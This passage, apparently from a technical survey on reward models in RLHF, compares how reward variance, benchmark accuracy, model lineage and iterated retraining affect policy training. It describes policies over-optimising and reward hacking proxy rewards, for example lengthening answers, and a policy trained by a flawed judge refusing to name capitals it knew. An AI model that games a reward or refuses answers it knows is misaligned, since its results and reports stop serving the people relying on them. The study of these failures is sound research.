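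| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

The clearest reversal is between two policies with the same base model, Llama-3.2-1B. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was better than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for the version that Razin and colleagues had fine-tuned, but worse for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Both differences were large compared with the variation between runs. The order of the reward variances also reversed, as the theory predicts. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the higher variance for the first policy (0.600 against 0.562) and the lower variance for the second (0.299 against 0.323).

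The results for the larger policies fit the theory less well. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average gain for all three, although RM-Tulu-V2-8B had higher reward variance for two of them. The training method also mattered. When Razin and colleagues repeated the one-billion-parameter runs with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the fine-tuned Llama but kept its lead over GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Pythia. The best reward model sometimes depends on the policy, but reward variance alone doesn't predict which one will be best.

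### Variance speeds up mistakes too

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward model's score for each policy. Yet it produced the smallest gain in gold reward for four policies and the second smallest for the other two. Training Pythia-1B with RM-Gemma-2B raised the reward model's score by 0.474 but the gold reward by only 0.108. Training the same policy with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised that model's score by 0.322 and the gold reward by 0.176.

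On UltraFeedback's answers, these two reward models were almost equally accurate, at 80.0% and 80.2%. On Pythia-1B's own answers, RM-Gemma-2B was right 63.9% of the time and GRM-Gemma-2-2B 70.0%. A developer who tested them only on UltraFeedback's answers would have missed this difference.

Under the exact solution, the true reward changes with η at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward. Splitting that covariance into its parts shows how variance and accuracy work together:

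$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{true},\text{proxy})=\text{correlation}\times\mathrm{SD}(\text{true})\times\mathrm{SD}(\text{proxy})$$

The sign of the correlation determines whether the answers get better or worse, while the spread of the proxy's scores affects only how fast they do so. In the three-answer example, doubling all the rewards would make quality peak at η = 5.5 instead of 11, and the whole gain would be gone by η = 12 instead of 24. The reward model's errors would be just as harmful, but the policy would reach them sooner.

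A useful reward model therefore needs to give widely spaced scores to answers that differ in ways that matter to people, and Razin and colleagues leave open how to train one. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments, and they suggest this is because it amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. Their optimiser, Adam, would also cancel much of the change, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. They also mention training the reward model to leave a larger margin between chosen and rejected answers. If raters chose some of those answers for their length or tone, the larger margin would also strengthen the reward model's preference for those traits.

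Combining several scores can reduce the reward variance. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model graded 16 answers per prompt from a four-billion-parameter policy against several criteria. The variance was 0.18 for completeness alone and 0.10 when the criteria were merged into a single score. Averaging an ensemble of reward models can have the same effect wherever its members disagree. This helps when the disagreement comes from errors, but weakens the signal when only some members detect a real difference.

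### How well accuracy predicts the result

Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts policy regret, the loss from training on a proxy instead of the ideal reward. They made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each served as the gold reward model for the other nine, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they calculated the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold model directly, so a ratio of 1 means no regret.

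The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

If a reward model's errors were only the normally distributed noise of regressional Goodhart, accuracy would be enough. Wen and colleagues' equations for that case reduce to a simple rule: with accuracy *a*, each unit of proxy reward gained through selection brings an expected gold reward of

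$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

That is 0.5 units at 75% accuracy and about 0.9 at 90%. Some results were far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly dropped under any proxy as n increased in best-of-n sampling. With another, it dropped noticeably under nearly all of them, even though some of the proxies were about as accurate as those in the first case. Regressional Goodhart can't explain this drop, so some of the errors must have been of another kind.

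One of their findings seems to count against coupling. Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers, instead of RewardBench's mixture of models, raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. However, their reward models shared a base model and differed only in how many training labels were flipped, so they probably made mistakes on similar kinds of answers. Testing on the policy's own answers helps most when reward models make mistakes on different kinds of answers, as RM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Gemma-2-2B did.

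The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs contained a middling and a poor answer for best-of-n, and a very good and a middling answer for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO moving the policy further towards high-reward answers. If they are right, a test on the initial policy's answers can miss the comparisons that matter later in training.

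Shang and colleagues found another way that a wrong reward can train a policy better than the true one. Suppose a tabular policy gives an excellent answer with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with probability 0.30 and a bad one with probability 0.69, and their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The slope for each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy moves quickly towards the mediocre answer and then gets stuck, because the excellent one has become too rare to have much influence. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer scores above average, and the policy moves towards it from the start.

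Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the true reward can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The true reward in this example also has a much higher variance, 0.70 against 0.04, so high initial variance can mean fast progress towards a merely acceptable answer. They saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, where one constraint might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, giving half the reward for each could result in a policy that met only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both.

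They used this analysis to design a measure of accuracy that depends on the policy. It ignores a ranking error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward, since training will generally make those answers less likely anyway. They trained four policies of one to three billion parameters against 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to pairs the policy was likely to produce, which is similar to the original definition of SEAM, did not consistently help. All the measures predicted the gain better when computed on answers to the training prompts than on RewardBench 2.

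## Seventeen reward models and one policy: the RewardBench 2 training runs

Many developers choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2*, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has almost 1,900 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing scores 25%. The six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety, keeping to the question, following precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), and ties. Ties questions have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores all the right answers above all the wrong ones, without a strong preference among the right ones. The final score is the average of the six domain scores.

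### The same reward models under best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues then tested whether reward models with high benchmark scores also give better results in use. In the first experiment, the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT (the institute's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B), wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected one answer per prompt. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. Stronger policies made a poor test because so many of their 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model mattered little.

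In its second experiment, RewardBench 2 used PPO to train the same policy against each of 17 of the paper's own reward models, with a KL penalty of λ = 0.05. It measured each run's average score on nine test sets at the run's best point. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with direct preference optimisation on the same kind of data reached 60.3.

The reward models differed in starting model and training comparisons. The Tulu set has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork set has 80,000 selected from existing datasets. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below cover different test sets, so they can't be compared.

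| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu models, Tulu comparisons included | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From Tulu models, Skywork comparisons only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From Tulu models, poor scorers | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

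The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but among the nine in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference after PPO. The policy trained with the reward model that scored 49.8 reached 60.2, and the policy trained with the one that scored 68.7 reached 59.8. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet they improved the policy by only 1.5 points on average, compared with 6.0 for those in the first row.

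Some of these runs differ only in the reward model's starting model. Three reward models were trained on the Tulu comparisons with the same learning rate and a single pass over the data. Policies trained with the two built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 59.5 and 60.3, while the policy trained with the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 56.4. The two Tulu-based runs had the same listed settings and ended 0.8 points apart, so the Llama-based run's deficit of three to four points is probably not chance.

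Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the policy's own lineage. The mismatch here is narrow because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Two reward models in the first row started from the finished Tulu model, which is several training stages past the policy, and they did as well as the rest.

RewardBench 2 attributes the weaker results with Skywork comparisons to a mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and those used in PPO. But the Tulu set is also more than three times as large as the Skywork set and includes answers written by Tulu 3 SFT itself. The Skywork-only reward models also did worse in best-of-16, behind eight of the nine in the first row, so they seem to have been worse at scoring this policy's answers from the start. The results for the Llama-based reward models are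 harder to explain, because those models were the best at scoring the policy's answers.

### Why best-of-n was spared

Best-of-16 is a mild form of optimisation. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, and it can only select answers that the initial policy wrote. If that policy gives an overrated answer once in a thousand attempts, the answer appears among the 16 draws for only 1.6% of prompts, whereas PPO can train the policy to give it often.

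Distribution shift could therefore explain the contrast. The Llama-based reward models may judge the initial policy's answers well but misjudge the answers it produces later in training. Distribution shift doesn't explain why a Tulu-based reward model trained on exactly the same comparisons would stay accurate for longer.

The missing part of the explanation may be something the reward model inherits from its starting model. Malik and colleagues gave their reward models answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own starting model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than reward models built on other starting models did. PPO against a Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's way of writing and lower its test results somewhat. Best-of-16 would not show this effect, because all 16 answers come from Tulu.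 Testing the idea would require comparing the trained policies' answers with Llama's.

The gap may have a more mundane cause, the scale of the scores. Best-of-n uses only their order, but in PPO, doubling the spread of the rewards has the same effect as halving λ. A penalty that suits one reward model may therefore be much too weak or too strong for another. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered λ to 0.0325 for the mismatched reward models, but this changed the optimisation strength by a factor of only 1.5. A better check would be to measure the variance of each reward model's scores on the policy's answers, as Razin and colleagues did.

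### Wrong for this policy, or for any policy?

Because it used only one policy, the experiment can't show whether a reward model suits Tulu badly or would train every policy badly. Testing this would require also training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against both kinds of reward model and checking whether their order reverses. The evidence on lineage also comes from only three mismatched reward models, all with the same starting model. Malik and colleagues left out reward models whose tokenizers differ from the policy's, including the Qwen family, because combining different tokenizers in PPO is complicated.

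Shang and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, in experiments with 13 reward models and four small policies. One of the 13 was the released Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward model from *RewardBench 2*, apparently the top scorer in the PPO runs. It produced some of the smallest gains in gold reward for all four policies, including two from the Llama family, so it may simply be a poor reward model to train with.

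They also used several reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers trained Llama and Qwen models on the same preference data. The table gives the gain in gold reward for four of these models. Gains can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Policy | Llama-3.2-1B reward model | Qwen3-1.7B reward model | Qwen3-4B reward model | Llama-3.1-8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
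| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.383 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.286 | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.213 | 2.203 | 2.201 | 2.179 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.234 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.213 |

The reward models rank in nearly the same order in every row, and the largest Llama reward model is always last. If a shared family helped much, the Llama reward models would lead in the first two rows and the Qwen ones in the third.

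The choice of policy could still matter a great deal. A reward model built on InternLM2 gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13 (0.281), but it lowered the gold reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945 and that of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by 0.969. Its accuracy on comparisons from the training prompts was 82.8%, about the same as the others'. Shared lineage can't explain this strong coupling, because the InternLM2 family is unrelated to any of the policies.

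Shang and colleagues measured success with ArmoRM, a Llama-based reward model, and used a simpler algorithm than PPO. A policy can gain reward from ArmoRM without getting better at mathematics or coding, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do weaken the case for a general rule about lineage.

Other studies also found that benchmark scores predict RL results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Shang and colleagues found a negative correlation for *RewardBench 2* too. RM-Gemma-2B picked the right answer for only 38.7% of the benchmark's prompts, yet it gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the second-largest gain of the 13 reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters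 and found that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than the RewardBench score. With the smallest reward model, scores rose mainly because answers got longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

### What reward models inherit

Preference training doesn't erase what a reward model learned earlier as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared how the models ranked words about individual achievement ("success", "skills") and words about relationships ("love", "friends"). Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the relationship words lower. In one pair that shared a developer and preference data, the Llama-based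 model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variants of "Love".

The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. To see whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and those based on Llama and Gemma.

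These experiments show inheritance for one-word answers, but they include no policy trained against the reward models. They trace the difference to pretraining, which Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share, but later training also affects the reward model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The *RewardBench 2* score was 64.9 starting from the pretrained model, 68.2 from Tulu 3 SFT and 72.8 from Llama 3.1 Instruct.

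Training data may still matter more than the starting model. *PoEM* (2026), which uses existing policies to predict the results of RL, tried to reproduce the scores of the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model by combining other reward models. Five smaller models from the same series, built on Qwen and Llama but trained on the same preference data, explained 87% of the variation in its scores between answers to the same prompt. Nine models from other groups explained 55%. Part of this difference may be due to quality, since the four of those nine with listed *RewardBench 2* results scored lower than the five Skywork models.

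### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model, meaning its data and training settings, and apply it to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This takes relatively little compute. Training an eight-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours per pass over the data, while each PPO run took 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for two days).

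The results support the advice only in part. The top scorer's recipe combined the Tulu and Skywork comparisons. A reward model built with that recipe from Tulu 3 SFT trained the policy to 60.4, far better than the 54.5 from the Llama-based original. But policies trained with reward models that used only the Tulu comparisons scored 59.5 to 60.7, so the recipe's higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit. A short trial run with the actual policy would be a sensible addition.

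### The same blind spots

A reward model from the same lineage as the policy may share its gaps in knowledge and its preferences, and so give high scores to the policy's mistakes. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which used a Qwen judge to train a Qwen policy to act as a caregiver, raises the possibility that such a policy learns Qwen's stylistic preferences instead of better care. The nine test sets in the PPO experiment would reveal little of this, because a policy can learn a stylistic bias without scoring lower in mathematics.

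Switching to a judge from another model family may not provide much independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that choosing judges from different providers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how such an error reaches a policy. Yue and Vance trained Llama and Qwen policies of seven to eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know", with language models as judges. At a strict threshold, a Qwen judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama policy then refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it had known before training. When the researchers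 blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

Shared lineage did not make this worse. With the same judge, the Qwen policy refused to name 82% of these capitals, fewer than the unrelated Llama policy. Judges from four companies were uncertain about largely the same capitals, and with a majority vote of five judges, the two policies still refused to name 85% and 95% of them.

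Yue and Vance also tested the grader most closely related to the policy, which is the policy itself before training. They rewarded an answer if it matched the one given in at least 20 of the policy's 32 earlier attempts. On average this worked almost as well as an answer key, and the policies refused only 9–11% of the capitals. On one dataset, however, the Qwen policy was so overconfident that its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 attempts agreed. The grader rewarded many of these errors, and the result was 3.4 points lower than with the answer key on a 100-point scale.

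*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) attributes the problem to judging without a reference answer, whichever model judges, and proposes that the judge commit to its own answer before it sees the policy's. This should keep a persuasive wrong answer from swaying the judge, but it would not catch a mistake that the judge and policy would each make independently. Where the doubt is about a whole category of questions, Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, and counting the rejections for each kind of question before training starts. In their experiments, overall accuracy and refusal rates after training did not reveal the lost category.

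## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

If a reward model's errors depend on the policy, it makes sense to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Developers were already doing this when Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. Bai and colleagues used their best policy to write new answers and had crowdworkers compare them. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, and repeated the process. Their data lacked comparisons between high-scoring answers, and they expected the policy to supply them.

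To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained two policies with about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of early models' answers. The other used an equal mixture of comparisons from early models, best-of-n selection, and policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The comparisons also got harder as the answers improved. The final reward model, trained on all the data, was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models, 70% of the best-of-n pairs and 67% of pairs from the RLHF policies.

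Meta's Llama 2 report similarly says that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of answers it has not seen, so Meta collected comparisons from the latest policy before each new round. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outsiders could not tell which parts of either project's procedure mattered, because they lacked full access to the data, models and training details.

### Four rounds in a simulation

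Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) analysed the procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold reward model. They adapted Coste and colleagues' set-up, with the same seven-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter proxies. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public simulation of RLHF, and the gold model labelled them. They then trained a new proxy on the labels and used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (λ = 0.0001). They ran almost every variant with eight random seeds.

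They varied three parts of the procedure:

| Part of the procedure | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds; a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round | All rounds worked best |
| Reward function | Latest reward model; mean or lowest score of all so far; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with the small proxies |
| Policy at the start of a round | Reference policy; last round's policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final weights | The reference policy was the most reliable |

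In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, with the policy restarting from the reference policy each time, the score stayed positive at that divergence whichever way the comparisons were combined. The variant that used only the latest comparisons gives the cleanest evidence for coupling, because its reward model had no more data than the first-round model and differed only in which policy's answers it had learned from. Using all the comparisons worked better, but by the fourth round that variant had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that more data delays over-optimisation.

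The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three. Some over-optimisation remained in every variant. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because a few badly overrated answers may barely change the average. The two distributions grew apart again at high KL divergence in all four rounds, fastest in the first.

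Larger proxies, with 160 million parameters, helped most when the reward function combined several models. With these proxies, using the mean or lowest of the models' scores gave results close to those from pooling all the comparisons.

The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. They had also lost much of the variety in their answers, which left later rounds with little to select from. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the reference policy avoids carrying over this damage, but it also discards what the policy learned in the previous round, so each round is limited to what a single run of PPO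 can achieve.

### How this compares with the predicted gain

Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold reward. Under that formula, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so gains that flatten after three rounds are roughly consistent with it.

They don't confirm it either, because the formula assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. The successful variants restarted the policy from its initial state and trained it again with a better reward model, which is closer to lowering β than to increasing k.

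The variant that did carry its policy over from round to round performed worst. This doesn't refute the formula, because under it a round that runs far enough past its peak ends in a loss, and these losses add up over successive rounds. Every round in the simulation lasted 6,000 steps, which took the first one well past its peak. A fair test would stop each round before its peak and start the next from there. Even then, the formula may be too optimistic, because it has no term for a policy's loss of variety.

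### Whether the process settles down

If the reward model is repeatedly retrained on the answers of each new policy it produces, it could in principle stop changing. In the theory of performative prediction, which concerns predictions that alter what they predict, such a model is called *stable*. Retraining is guaranteed to converge steadily to a stable model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, and Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally violates this condition.

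In the three-answer example, training only on fresh comparisons can bring back an error that an earlier round corrected. At η = 50, the policy gives the poor answer C 86% of the time. Suppose new comparisons lower C's reward from 0.64 to 0.44, which puts it below A's. The optimal policy then gives C only 0.03% of the time. In the next round, only about one pair in 1,800 would include C, so 1,000 fresh comparisons would probably not include it, and a reward model trained on them alone could overrate C again. Keeping the old comparisons prevents this, which may partly explain why pooling all the rounds worked best.

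Shorter rounds would give the policy less time to exploit each reward model, but retraining both models from scratch every time takes a lot of compute. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several schedules for training a nine-billion-parameter Gemma policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They simulated human choices with a separate reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. One schedule collected all the choices in advance. Another retrained the policy and its reward model from their starting points after every 25,600 choices, and a third adjusted both slightly after every 64.

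Both schedules with fresh comparisons did much better than collecting everything in advance. The best version used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance reached with 200,000 collected in advance. That version also selected which answers to compare, so frequent updates alone don't explain the tenfold saving. It generated 16 answers per prompt and selected the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks disagreed most.

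Earlier algorithms with frequent updates improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which made each sampled answer slightly more likely than its score alone would have made it. They used the same simulated judge to supply the labels and measure the results.

### Reweighting old comparisons

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to adapt the reward model using only the comparisons a developer already has. They start by arguing that an ordinary reward model can stay wrong even with unlimited data.

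The argument applies when the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement on every answer. Training then finds a compromise that favours the most common answers in the data. Suppose answers improve by one point per 100 words up to 300 words and get worse at the same rate after that, but the reward model can only learn a single rate for all lengths. If the reference policy writes between 100 and 300 words, the best rate is +1, and ten billion comparisons will give the same result as ten thousand. Once the policy writes between 300 and 500 words, the best rate is −1, but the reward model still uses +1 because nothing in the training procedure updates it.

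*Importance weighting*, a standard statistical method, corrects for this by counting each old comparison according to how likely the current policy π would be to produce it:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. In the example, the few long answers in the old data would carry most of the weight, and the learned rate would turn negative. The method needs the old data to contain answers like those the policy now writes. In theory a language model gives every answer some probability, but a finite dataset may contain no answers of that kind.

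Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as the amount of data grows. The bound on its error is proportional to the largest weight, so doubling that weight typically requires four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

The weights for whole answers can be enormous. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical answer from the current policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy, so a pair of them would have a weight of nearly 500 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001.

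They trained each policy in two or three stages, retraining the reward model between stages. They also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy each time, on the grounds that the reward model is now most accurate there. An eight-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels and judged the results. The table gives win rates against the reference answers in each dataset, with three stages for the corrected method:

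| Task and policy | DPO | Ordinary RL | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the reweighting may have contributed little to them. The method raises each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014 and a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into 1.11, so the retrained reward model treats nearly all the old comparisons alike. In a test with a single seed, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the two-stage method won 68.6%. Moving the KL reference point while keeping the *old* reward model achieved most of that gain, with a win rate of 67.5%.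 The third stage raised the full method's win rate to 71.7%. The test did not include retraining with equal weights, which would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the reweighting.

Moving the reference point also weakens the penalty. To check whether a weaker penalty could explain the result, Ackermann and colleagues varied λ in ordinary PPO, but no setting matched their method. They also found that retraining after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining more often, probably because PPO's estimate of expected reward takes time to adjust to each new reward model.

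In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer a later explanation that has less to do with the reward model's training data. They connect a reward model's accuracy to how flat the objective is around the policy, and report that resetting the reference point leads to flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. If so, the policy can move to where a fixed reward model is more accurate, instead of the reward model having to be retrained as the policy changes.

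### Learning from the policy without new labels

Other methods train the reward model on the policy's latest answers, using labels from the reward model itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) introduced an early version and reported better results than PPO. In the off-policy correction experiments, a reimplementation with synthetic labels did worse than PPO on summaries (57.1% against 62.9% with Pythia 1B).

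In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce R2M, which feeds the policy's hidden states to the reward model alongside the text. The hidden states are the numbers the policy's last layer computes while processing an answer. A small attention module picks out the relevant parts and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The hidden states have little influence at first and more as training proceeds.

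After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the reward model as if a rater had preferred the higher one. A second loss term favours scores that make one answer stand out from the rest. To save computation, R2M updates only the attention module and the final scoring layer.

The table shows results with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. The dialogue column gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with another model's.

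| Reward model | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no retraining | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Retraining on the reward model's own labels improved dialogue slightly but made summaries considerably worse. With the policy's hidden states added, retraining improved both. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the dialogue result fell to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run.

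Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed a different method, SAVE, in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (May 2026). SAVE adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average reward the current policy will earn on a prompt. It treats answers that score above this average as good examples and those below it as bad ones. It discards answers close to the average, strictly at first and less strictly later, and then trains the reward model to push the two groups' scores further apart.

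SAVE raised a three-billion-parameter reward model's average score on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 when Qwen3-4B supplied the answers, and to 76.7 when the weaker Qwen2.5-3B did. Further training on existing comparisons gave 76.4. With the policy frozen, SAVE reached 76.5 and 76.4, so updating the policy added 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.3 with Qwen2.5-3B. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as R2M does, brought almost no improvement. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that both answers may be equally correct, in which case the reward model learns to exaggerate superficial differences.

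They also reran R2M with their own reward model and found smaller benefits. Huang and colleagues had reported that R2M raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO from 22.7% to 25.8%. In the rerun, that rate rose from 16.3% to 17.5%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 24.4% to 21.1%. The two experiments used different reward models and opponents, so only the changes can be compared, and only roughly.

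SAVE's improved reward model worked better on a fresh copy of the policy than on the one it had trained alongside. With Qwen3-4B, the length-corrected win rate was 51.7% with the original reward model, 53.3% when the policy and reward model trained together, and 54.2% for the fresh copy. With Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 16.3%, 17.9% and 20.2%. This is a counterexample to McKinney and colleagues' earlier finding, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), that reward models trained online with one policy may not be effective for a completely new one. However, the fresh copy started from the same model as the original policy, so it probably produced similar answers during training.

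### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes joint updating to its limit. Rearranging the exact solution for the KL-penalised policy gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Any policy therefore defines an *implicit* reward model, which scores an answer by how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does. DPO fits this implicit reward directly to human comparisons. Updating the policy also updates the reward model, because they are the same network.

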